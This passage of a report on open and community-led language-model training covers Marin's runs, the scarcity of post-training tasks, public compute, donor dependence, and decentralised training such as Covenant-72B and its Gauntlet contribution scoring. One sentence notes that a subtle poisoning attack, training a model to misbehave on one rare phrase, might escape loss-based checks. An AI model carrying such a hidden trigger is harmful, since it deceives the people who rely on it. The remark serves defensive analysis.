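Magic also gives some reason for hope, because it got this far without a large company's supply of chips. Marin has made similar progress on a smaller scale. Hall reports that Marin's first mixture-of-experts recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory and 3.6 times as efficient in practice on Google's chips. But companies can copy that recipe without having to publish anything in return, so an open project finds it hard to get ahead by research alone.

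Developing better methods also takes compute. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for large ones, so researchers have to test ideas at a fairly large scale to know which are worth keeping. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A project with enough chips for one big run but few experiments will learn slowly, however clever its staff are.

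### Why post-training is harder to do in the open

Text for pretraining is a much smaller problem now than it was for BigScience. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that Marin began with 152 open datasets containing 25 trillion tokens. Recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion. The team removed duplicates and any text that matched benchmark answers, the fault that had spoiled Marin 32B, and sorted the rest into 200 groups by topic and quality. It then trained more than 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups to estimate which mixture would give the best test scores. BLOOM's volunteers had refused to choose text by its effect on test scores.

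Post-training has no comparable supply of data. Hall (2026) explains in *There is no posttraining data commons* that people had spent decades filling the internet with documents, but reinforcement learning needs tasks. The model attempts each task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each task needs a setting that the computer can restore exactly, a clear goal, tools, and a grader that can tell success from failure. The internet contains very few such tasks.

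Software is the main exception, because programmers save every version of their work and write automatic tests for it. Even there, most of the material can't be turned into sound tasks. SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 open-source programs. Only 11,407 came with both a description of the problem and a test, and only 2,294 of those would still run. OpenAI later paid 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the tasks, and they flagged more than two thirds as unclear, unfairly graded or otherwise faulty. If the rest were no better, fewer than one in a hundred of the original changes made a sound task. An audit of some of the 500 tasks that OpenAI kept found more faults.

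Hall compares this work to manufacturing, and a well-funded company can pay for it. Feuer says that other young laboratories buy private sets of tasks from brokers and hire engineers to build their own reinforcement learning software, because the open-source versions are immature. Marin couldn't do the same because it wanted every ingredient to be public, so it built its own system around two open-source programs, SkyRL and Harbor.

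The team used that system to make over 100 post-trained versions of Snowball. The version it released descends from 14 of them. Some learned from sample answers and others from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The team also trained on preferences between possible next tokens, and merged models by combining their weights. Most versions got worse on at least some of the benchmarks.

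Merging specialist models may suit a community better than any part of pretraining, because separate groups could each work on a specialist. Lambert notes that in 2026 several developers began training many specialist models and combining them into one. Something like this has started at Marin, where Snowball was the first model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. Two were at Berkeley and one at the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany. They worked on command-line tasks, correcting mistakes, coding and the reinforcement-learning software.

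Such contributions don't remove the need for computers. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is becoming as inaccessible as pretraining was in early 2023. A model learns from a great many attempts at tasks, and each attempt can now take a long time on expensive chips. In one day of a production run at Microsoft, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem lasted 7 minutes, while the median attempt at a software engineering task lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

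### Staff and continuity

Marin 32B shows the effects of having too few people. The fix for the loss spikes was already public, and other developers had recommended it. A larger team might have tested it beforehand, and would have been more likely to notice test questions in an old file. By contrast, the project hardly slowed down when Hall was on holiday and then ill for weeks before the 535B run. A year earlier, it had only one full-time employee and would have stopped.

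Skilled people can be hard to keep, and universities also have trouble giving them enough computing power. Tim O'Donnell, who moved to Open Athena after years in academic research, says in *Meet our team* (Bushwick, 2026) that the compute behind current models is out of reach for all but perhaps the very biggest academic laboratories. BigScience had a supercomputer but no permanent staff. Marin now has both, but how long it keeps them depends on its funders.

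Temporary access to chips affects a model's design as well as its size. The GB200s arrived in mid-July, and Marin wanted the best model it could have by December. Dial allowed about 25 days to prepare, 80 to train and 15 in reserve. Each week the team asked whether another week of tuning would improve the model more than another week of training. It also avoided designs that differed much from its previous two models, because a failed run would have been such a serious setback. A company that trains several large models a year can take more risk with one of them.

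### Which cause weighs most?

Post-training probably accounts for the largest part of the gap in models that people can use. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Those scores fit the scale of Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. The 22-point gain is therefore worth about 19 months of progress, almost as long as Snowball's whole lag behind closed models.

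The comparison shows how far apart two models can be when their pretraining is equally good, and public data and tools are weakest for post-training. It doesn't show that post-training accounts for 19 months of Snowball's lag, because Snowball has had some reinforcement learning and its base model is small.

Compute comes second on this evidence, though it is hard to separate from the other shortages. A project needs compute to test new methods and to run millions of attempts at tasks, so more chips would ease every other shortage a little. Secret methods may become more important if OpenAI's recent progress in pretraining continues. Staffing no longer seems to be Marin's tightest limit, but most community projects are still more like Marin was when it was.

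Marin 535B will be a better test than Snowball. If its base model predicts text about as well as companies' released base models, but its post-trained version is still a year behind their post-trained models, then money for tasks, graders and long reinforcement-learning runs would help more than another donation of chips for pretraining.

### Public computers

Apertus shows that a government can supply enough compute for a large pretraining run. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre trained the model on Alps, a public machine in Lugano, and released it in September 2025. Mozilla praises this model for its openness. Its developers reported training the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, which gives the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the table. No volunteer project has come close to using that much compute. BLOOM, which was also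 trained on a public machine, used about a sixteenth as much.

Besides doing well on benchmarks, the developers of Apertus wanted to cover more than a thousand languages and respect website owners who had opted out of AI training. Its modest standing among open-weight models is therefore only partly a sign of weaker methods. Still, it means that a public computer and a competent team aren't enough to produce a leading model.

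In the European Union the work is more scattered. OpenEuroLLM brought together 20 universities, companies and computing centres in February 2025 to build open models for Europe's languages, with a budget of €37.4 million. In a separate competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, the EU chose a smaller consortium of the Italian company Domyn and two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The consortium must produce an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages.

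Domyn and its partners are using JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany that hundreds of projects share. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes their tests of a model with 952 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active. At first each chip processed only 90 tokens a second. JUPITER was built for science in general, and the connections between its nodes are 36 times slower than the link between each graphics chip and its own processor. The engineers raised the speed to about 1,300 tokens a second by reorganising the calculation and moving some data off the graphics chips.

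That is fast enough to be useful. The tests used 384 chips, each processing 1,300 tokens a second, and at that rate they would take about 417 days to get through Marin's 18 trillion tokens. About 2,000 chips could do it in 80 days if the speed per chip held up. JUPITER has around 24,000 chips, so the run would occupy about a twelfth of the machine for less than three months. The difficulty is persuading the other users to give up that much of it, repeatedly, for models that will soon be out of date. The consortium has shown that it can train at this speed, but it hasn't yet produced a finished model.

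Whether this counts as community-led is debatable, because Domyn is a company gaining experience on machines that taxpayers bought. In return, the public gets an open model, and the engineers have contributed some of their improvements to PyTorch, which many other projects use. That is a reasonable exchange if the release includes the data and code, but with only the weights, the public will mostly have subsidised another supplier.

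In the United States, Ai2 has the largest grant of this kind for its fully open work. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million over five years, with $75 million from the foundation and $77 million from Nvidia. Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, trained Ai2's Olmo 3 model again from scratch on Google's chips and matched the original on text that neither model had seen. They chose Olmo 3 because Ai2 publishes its data, code, settings, intermediate copies and logs, which made this unusually thorough check possible.

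Even so, the future of Olmo is uncertain. Some people said in June 2026 that Ai2 had stopped training new Olmo models from scratch. The release dates don't show whether this is true, because a pause of several months would not be unusual. Lambert, who worked on the series and now runs a separate organisation called Trillium Labs, lists OLMo 2 in November 2024, Olmo 3 a year later and Olmo Hybrid in March 2026. But a five-year grant doesn't oblige an institute to keep competing in pretraining, and if Ai2 changed its priorities, the United States would have very few other organisations pretraining models in the open.

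### Depending on one donor

Marin has replaced one rich donor with another. Google's chips trained everything up to Snowball, and the Huang foundation paid for the 535B run. Both donors have commercial ties to the results. Nvidia profits when open models create demand for chips, so it shares Marin's interest in those models, but it has no interest in software that makes it easy to switch to another company's chips.

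There is no sign that the foundation has influenced what Marin's models learn. Doing so quietly would be difficult, because the team publishes its data recipe, code and experiments as it goes, and outsiders watch the training live. A donor could more easily influence which projects happen, by choosing the kind of chip and the length of the grant, or by declining to renew it. These decisions would not appear in the public record of a training run.

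The dependence extends beyond money to data. Seven parts of Nemotron-CC, a collection that Nvidia filtered from public web pages, made up 97% of the text in Marin 32B's main pretraining mix. Held lists Nvidia, Ai2, Hugging Face and an EU project as the suppliers of most of the tokens for the 535B model. Nvidia also pays half of Ai2's grant. Nvidia therefore has a part in the chips, data and funding of the best-known fully open projects in the United States.

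People who hold copies of Marin's weights, data and code could carry on without the foundation or Open Athena, but a donor can end the supply of new models.

Public funding transfers that power to governments. The EU's competition sets the minimum size of the model and the languages it must cover, and a new government could cancel the next competition. At least those conditions are public, and voters can object to them. Relying on several donors with different interests would be safer than relying on one, whether public or private. Pooling privately owned machines over the internet might reduce the need for donors, if it works at this scale. Marin is partly protected because its software has now run on both Google's and Nvidia's chips, and its scheduler can use machines in many places. But it will still need someone to provide the machines when its year of donated computing runs out.

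## Can people train a competitive model together over the internet?

People who have never met have trained a usable language model together over ordinary internet connections, though not one that competes with today's leading models. Developers call this method decentralised training, and it uses machines in many places that belong to many owners. The largest such run produced Covenant-72B, which came out in March 2026 and roughly matched a model Meta had released in July 2023.

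### The bandwidth problem

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every participant holds a full copy of the model, processes different text, and works out how the weights should change. They average their changes before the next batch so the copies stay identical. Chips in a data centre can exchange hundreds of gigabits a second, thousands of times more than the 60 or so megabits a second that a typical home connection can upload.

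Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if people with such connections trained a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million means updating the weights about 235,000 times. For each update, a participant would have to send and receive a 32-bit number for every parameter:

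2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits a second ≈ 8 days

If each update took 8 days, 235,000 updates would take more than 5,000 years. Finishing each exchange within ten minutes would limit the model to about 600 million parameters.

Home computers also differ in speed, disconnect without warning, and may belong to people who cheat. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can deal with those problems and considers bandwidth the harder one.

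### Fewer and smaller exchanges

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent by having each participant train alone for many steps before they all average their changes. According to Epoch AI, participants can take up to 500 steps alone with only a small loss of quality, which would cut the 5,000 years to about ten. Quality falls because each participant's copy of the model learns from different text, so the copies diverge between exchanges.

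Participants can also make each message smaller. For INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model from 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect had participants exchange changes every 100 steps and round each one to 8 bits. There were up to 14 participants, each with eight H100 chips. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging changes, which left their chips idle for nearly a fifth of the time.

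Sending only the largest changes saves even more bandwidth. The small changes still matter, because a weight may need many of them in the same direction, so each participant keeps the unsent changes and adds them to the next round's. SparseLoCo, the method used to train Covenant-72B, combines this with DiLoCo's approach of having each participant train alone for long stretches.

Let w be the weights everyone shares at the start of a round, v one participant's weights after training alone, and e the unsent changes left over from earlier rounds. Then:

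d = w − v

s = 0.95 × e + d

m = the largest values in s, rounded

new e = s − m

new w = w − α × (average of everyone's m)

The first line computes how far this participant's weights have moved. The second adds the leftovers, shrunk by 5% so that very old ones fade. The participant sends m and keeps the remainder as the new e. Everyone then applies the same average, so the copies are identical again. α sets how far the shared weights move. It was 1 for most of the Covenant-72B run, and the team lowered it to 0.65 when progress slowed near the end.

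Suppose one weight moves by 0.3 in every round, and only totals above 1 are large enough to send. The participant's total for that weight grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then 0.856, then 1.113, so the participant sends it in the fourth round.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divide the model's values into blocks of 4,096 and send only the 64 largest from each block. Twelve bits are enough to give a value's position in its block, because 2¹² = 4,096, and two more bits give its size as one of four levels. The saving compared with sending every value at 32 bits is:

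4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

64 × (12 + 2) = 896 bits

131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146

The participants also exchange only once every 30 steps, so each of them uploads about 4,400 times less than in the naive scheme.

Discarding so much precision hardly hurt performance in small tests. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) trained models of 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, with eight participants exchanging updates every 15 steps. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69 and DiLoCo reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when participants sent about 3% of the values and 2.79 when they sent about 0.8%. Covenant-72B's participants sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or about 1.6%, which is between those two settings.

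Surprisingly, sending 3% of the changes worked better than sending all of them with DiLoCo. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the unsent changes act as momentum, building up in directions that recur over several rounds and keeping the weights moving that way. Nobody has run the same comparison on a model the size of Covenant-72B, which is 140 times as large, so it is uncertain how much quality that model lost.

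### Splitting the model between machines

All these methods require each participant to hold the whole model, and a 72-billion-parameter model doesn't fit on a home computer. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers. Each machine runs its layers and passes the results to a machine that holds the next ones. SWARM, a 2023 method, assigns several machines to each group of layers, so that the others can take over if any fail.

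This approach suits large models better than small ones. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data the machines have to pass on but quadruples the arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network. Pluralis, a company that builds decentralised training systems, reduces the traffic with a technique called Protocol Models. It restricts the intermediate results to a small set of possible directions, which makes them up to 100 times smaller.

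Pluralis used this to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them consumer graphics chips. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the system did 63% as much training as one machine with eight H100s. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an averaging round.

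At one point in May 2026, the run's public dashboard showed Pluralis itself providing 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. Contributors needed a connection of 200 megabits a second in both directions, more than three times the typical home upload speed.

### Sharing out reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute over the internet than pretraining, because each machine can generate the model's attempts at a task on its own. The machines need updated weights from time to time, but weights two to five training steps old are good enough, so they can keep working while they download the next version.

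Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 over the internet, starting from QwQ-32B, an existing model from Alibaba. More than 800 nodes used the model to attempt tasks, while a smaller group of machines updated its weights. The team discarded any task on which every attempt earned the same score, since the model had nothing to learn from it. The nodes attempting tasks used four times as much compute as the machines updating the weights.

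Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* reports that generating attempts often takes more than 90% of a run's time. Pluralis does that part on Macs, which have enough memory for it, and computes the updates on a data-centre chip.

If post-training is the main reason community models are behind, this could be the most useful thing for volunteers to do with their computers. They would still need a good base model, as well as the tasks and graders that Marin found scarce. Prime Intellect itself trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 chips in a central cluster.

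### How the Covenant-72B run worked

Covenant AI, a company, organised the Covenant-72B run on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing to AI projects. Anyone could join the run without approval, whereas earlier projects had chosen their participants. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, for example, describes a network that starts with only approved members. Nous used the network to train the 40-billion-parameter model Consilience.

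Few people could afford to take part. Each participant, or peer, needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of renting them at about $50 an hour, or roughly $36,000 for a month of continuous work. Cruz works at Macrocosmos, which runs a rival project, but the objection about cost is fair. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peers over the run, with no more than 20 contributing to any one round.

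In each round, the peers trained alone for 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They uploaded their changes to Cloudflare, a commercial storage service, and downloaded one another's.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper, which are 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads per peer. At those speeds, a peer would need 143 seconds to upload one message for a model of this size, which is about 2 gigabytes, and around ten minutes to download everyone else's. The peers probably had faster links, as machines in data centres usually do. On slower links they would still have spent most of their time training, but a typical home connection would need more than four minutes just to upload.

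Lidin and colleagues had to change their plans when fewer peers joined than they expected. Developers normally make each adjustment to the weights smaller as training goes on, following a schedule they set in advance. With fewer peers, each step processed less text, so the run needed more steps. The team kept the size of the adjustments constant for 13,500 steps and then let it shrink again.

### Scoring strangers' work

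An open training run needs a way to reject bad contributions. A peer might send random numbers to collect the reward, copy someone else's work, or try to damage the model. Covenant AI does this with Gauntlet, a system in which a participant called a validator scores the others' contributions.

In the main test, the validator measures the model's loss on a small sample of text, applies one peer's changes, and measures the loss again. If the loss falls, the changes helped. Testing every peer this way in every round would take too much computing, so the validator tests a few at a time and keeps a running ranking. It also makes quick checks on all peers, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date.

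Each peer is assigned its own text, which helps the validator catch copying. Honest training on that text should improve the model's predictions of it more than of other text. A peer whose changes help more with random text gets a negative score. The system also scales each contribution relative to the typical size, so no peer can dominate the average by sending very large changes.

On average, 24.4 peers sent changes in each round and 16.9 had theirs accepted. Some of the others had failed the checks, but some were spares, because the system attracts slightly more peers than it needs so that it can replace any that leave. The figures therefore don't show how much cheating Gauntlet caught. The best evidence that Gauntlet worked is that the model turned out well, although a subtle attack, such as training the model to misbehave on one rare phrase, might not affect the loss on ordinary text.

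### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compared the base model with two earlier decentralised models and with two models of similar size trained in data centres: K2, from the open project LLM360, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B. They ran every test themselves under the same conditions. The compute figures in the table use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
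|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained over the internet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
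| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B is far better than the earlier decentralised models. One of them, Consilience, did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four answers, though Nous Research was still working on it. Covenant-72B scores slightly higher than the data-centre models on MMLU but lower on HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

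It also used little more than half of LLaMA-2-70B's compute, but that does not show that decentralised training wastes little, because the training data differed too. Covenant AI could use DCLM, a newer and carefully filtered collection of web text, and finished with a blend that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues themselves think differences in data and recipe explain most of the differences in scores. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same text in a data centre, but nobody has paid for one at this size.

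The age of these rivals matters more to anyone hoping to use the model. LLaMA-2-70B was 32 months old when Covenant-72B came out. Covenant-72B also scored about the same on MMLU as DeepMind's Chinchilla did in 2022 with slightly more compute, although different teams ran the two tests.

The chat version has similar limits. It scored 64.7% on following precise instructions, against 45.5% for the chat version of K2 and 40.7% for that of LLaMA-2-70B, and it also beat both on a test of competition mathematics. It scored well below K2 on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) and on a set of hard reasoning tasks (55.0% against 69.8%). Covenant AI trained it on sample conversations without long reasoning, and extended the amount of text it can handle at once from 2,048 tokens to about 8,000, while the leading open-weight models accept a million.

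The run impressed Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had called BLOOM both a template and a cautionary tale. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) writes that decentralised training could shift the frontier from a few companies to a "larger federated collective", but only if it catches up. He says Covenant-72B has "vague utility" and is still "a long way from the frontier". Its training run used about 160 chips, while companies train their leading models on tens or hundreds of thousands. Clark can imagine many of the models on people's own devices coming from decentralised runs, while companies' closed models dominate in the cloud.

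### Can decentralised runs grow fast enough?

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs had recently grown 5-fold a year. In December 2025 the frontier was about 1,000 times ahead. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink to a quarter of its size every year:

years to catch up = log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5.0

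Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would be right for a gap of about 2,000-fold. Either way, decentralised runs would catch up in late 2030 or 2031.

Recent growth has been much slower. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out 16 months earlier. That is 4.7-fold growth a year, slightly slower than at the frontier, so the gap would never close at that rate. Two runs are weak evidence for a trend, but the 20-fold rate is measured from 2020, when projects used so little compute that it was easy to multiply.

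The starting gap may be smaller than Epoch AI assumed, since Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ operations for most of its 2026 models is about 210 times Covenant-72B's compute. A gap of that size would close in just under four years at Epoch AI's rates but, like the larger gap, would not close at the recent rate.

Nobody appears to have finished a larger decentralised run between March and early December 2026. Some projects have trained models with more parameters, but on far less text:

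| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ |

Macrocosmos calls Orion-100B the largest decentralised pretraining run, but the company stopped it after two days because of the cost. Cruz presents it as a test of whether splitting a model between single chips works at this size. The run used 48 chips of one type in five American data centres, so it didn't yet test training on home computers or with strangers taking part. At 9,000 tokens a second, it would take almost four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B did. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* also describes the 13-billion-parameter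 run as a systems test.

Another company, 0G, says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model over ordinary connections in 2025. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) reported that 0G had begun retraining it in public. But 0G describes its own system as a training framework and Covenant-72B as the working model that people can download.

Cruz's case for splitting the model is partly about price. One chip for Orion costs $1.25 an hour to rent, so many more people could join. A complete copy of the model needs 16 of them, at $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant peer. But Nvidia rates those 16 older A100 chips at about 5,000 trillion operations a second in total, and the Covenant peer's eight B200s at around 18,000 trillion, so Orion costs more per operation.

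### The cost of adding participants

In data-parallel training, each additional participant also makes the others' work slightly less effective. Epoch AI draws on tests in which going from one participant to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that cost keeps growing at the same rate, then for n participants:

compute needed ÷ compute needed in one data centre = n^0.195

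The exponent comes from the tests, since 8^0.195 is 1.5. By this formula, a network of 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute to produce an equally good model. That would add about 1.3 years to Epoch AI's catch-up time. Nobody has tested anything close to 10,000 participants, so the real multiple could be much higher or lower.

Covenant AI limited this penalty by using a few very large peers, and researchers are working on methods that reduce it. In *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy et al., 2026), each participant sends a small selection of its weights to a few others, chosen at random in each round, so no participant has to receive data from all the others. With 32 participants, this method reached a lower loss with less traffic than the other decentralised methods tested. The result is promising but preliminary, because the model had only 134 million parameters.

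### Who would supply the computers?

Epoch AI thinks much larger runs are technically possible, and its main doubt is whether anyone will assemble the machines. It looks at two older networks to judge how far such projects might grow. One of them, Folding@home, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, and reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. At that speed, a network could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, over 40 times as many as Covenant-72B took and eight times as many as Marin's largest run.

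Epoch AI also puts the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, which would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days. But the batch sizes and timings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶. Folding@home was about 35 times as fast as that, which is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised networks could grow by at least 30 times. The lower speed also means that one of today's largest data centres, at 3 × 10²⁰, is more than 4,000 times as fast as Covenant AI's network, not 300 times as Epoch AI wrote.

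The comparison with Folding@home makes training a language model this way look easier than it is. Folding@home's volunteers could run separate simulations without constantly exchanging results, and the total assumes that their machines would train at full speed.

Bitcoin gives a much higher figure. Epoch AI values the machines that maintain it at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Bitcoin machines can't train language models, but their value shows how much people will spend on hardware when a network pays them to run it.

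Those payments would be harder to arrange for a training network. Anyone can check a Bitcoin miner's answer almost instantly, while Gauntlet's validator has to run a large model to judge each contribution. Bitcoin also creates an asset that people want to hold, whereas a training network that gives its model away needs another source of money.

Volunteers with ordinary computers, whether unpaid or working for small rewards, have achieved very little so far. In a run on the Bittensor project Train at Home, 815 participants using consumer machines trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 4.5 billion tokens in 13 days, according to TAO Daily's *How IOTA is Turning People’s MacBooks Into a Global AI Training Swarm*. That took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at half its peak speed could do in about 23 hours.

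CrowdGPT, a volunteer project that began in 2026, is at an even earlier stage. Its first model, *Crowd-v1*, has about 658 million parameters, which are still set to random numbers. Volunteers are supposed to download it and train it together, but according to its page it can't yet produce coherent text. Training it fully, at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than Train at Home's run. A few hundred people could realistically do that, but the model would be much weaker than ones they can already download.

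### Who controls a decentralised run?

Decentralised projects still have people in charge. On Bittensor, validators lock up tokens as a deposit, called a stake, then judge contributions and assign rewards. According to Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report from Covenant AI's training project, the validator with the largest stake also keeps the saved copies of the model that late joiners need. That gives one participant a lot of power over who can take part.

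Pluralis openly uses a gatekeeper program called the Authorizer. It tests a new machine's speed and connection, checks that it runs an unmodified copy of the software, assigns it some of the model's layers, and issues it a short-lived pass. Machines with valid passes can then verify one another without contacting the Authorizer again. These checks protect the run from sabotage, but they also let Pluralis exclude anyone by refusing to renew their pass.

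Contributors to a Pluralis run may not receive the model. Each machine holds only a few layers, and *Agora* presents this as an advantage, because the network could then earn money from a model that no single participant can take away. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) goes further and describes people training and using a model together without anyone being able to assemble its full weights. This might solve the problem of who pays. But users could run such a model only through the network, so it would be a closed model with many owners. Users could not keep a copy in case the network shut down or excluded them.

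Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. In April 2026, a month after the release, the company left Bittensor, alleging that one of Bittensor's founders controlled the network, which he denied. People who had downloaded the model could keep using it. But the split makes it harder to train a successor, because Covenant AI had the training method and the team, while Bittensor had the reward system and many of the people willing to rent B200s for the training.

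## Do models released by companies already provide the check?

Companies already release open-weight models that are good enough for much paid work, so customers can bargain with OpenAI or Anthropic without waiting for community projects. For ordinary tasks, these models provide most of the check that supporters hope community projects will provide. But the strongest of them come from a few companies, mostly Chinese, that are not obliged to keep releasing weights.

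### What American companies use

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating why American businesses were adopting Chinese AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that businesses chose these models because they were inexpensive, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. The Republican chairmen of both committees want to reverse the trend, which they compare to the spread of cheap Huawei network equipment. They therefore have some reason to overstate it, but much of the detail came from the companies.

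Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run.

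Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb keeps its copies of Alibaba's models on servers in the United States, where Alibaba can't switch them off or raise the price. DoorDash says it could stop using most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that forms part of a larger system could take up to six months. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use free models.

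Use of open-weight models, measured in tokens, grew rapidly in 2026. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models. Its *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 31% of tokens there in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a 56% share in August on a similar service run by the software company Vercel. Cloutier and colleagues found that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day that month. That was twice the volume of OpenAI's interface for developers at the end of March, though OpenAI's volume had probably grown by August.

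These counts exaggerate the importance of open models. Much of the growth comes from agents, which send the same instructions and files back to the model at every step. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Marketplace users can also switch models unusually easily. Large companies often buy directly from a developer, so their use doesn't appear in these counts.

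### How much cheaper are open models?

The saving looks largest when measured per token. *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's autumn report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives list prices of $4.40 per million output tokens for Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 also did better than Claude Fable 5 at designing a web page from a single request.

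Customers pay for finished work, though, and models can use very different numbers of tokens to do the same job. The same report covers DeepSWE, a test of software engineering in which every model worked through the same agent software. GLM-5.3 completed 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 per task, and Fable 5 completed 70% at $13.41. Dividing the cost by the success rate gives the price of a completed task:

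GLM-5.3: 3.99 ÷ 0.69 = $5.78

Fable 5: 13.41 ÷ 0.70 = $19.16

The open model did the work for less than a third of the price. That is a large saving, but much smaller than the elevenfold difference in output token prices. The best model on the test, which completed 74% of the tasks, would still be worth more to some customers.

Other comparisons give smaller savings. Mozilla found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index and cost 60% as much. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculated in July that the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The cheapest such model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, was about 90% cheaper.

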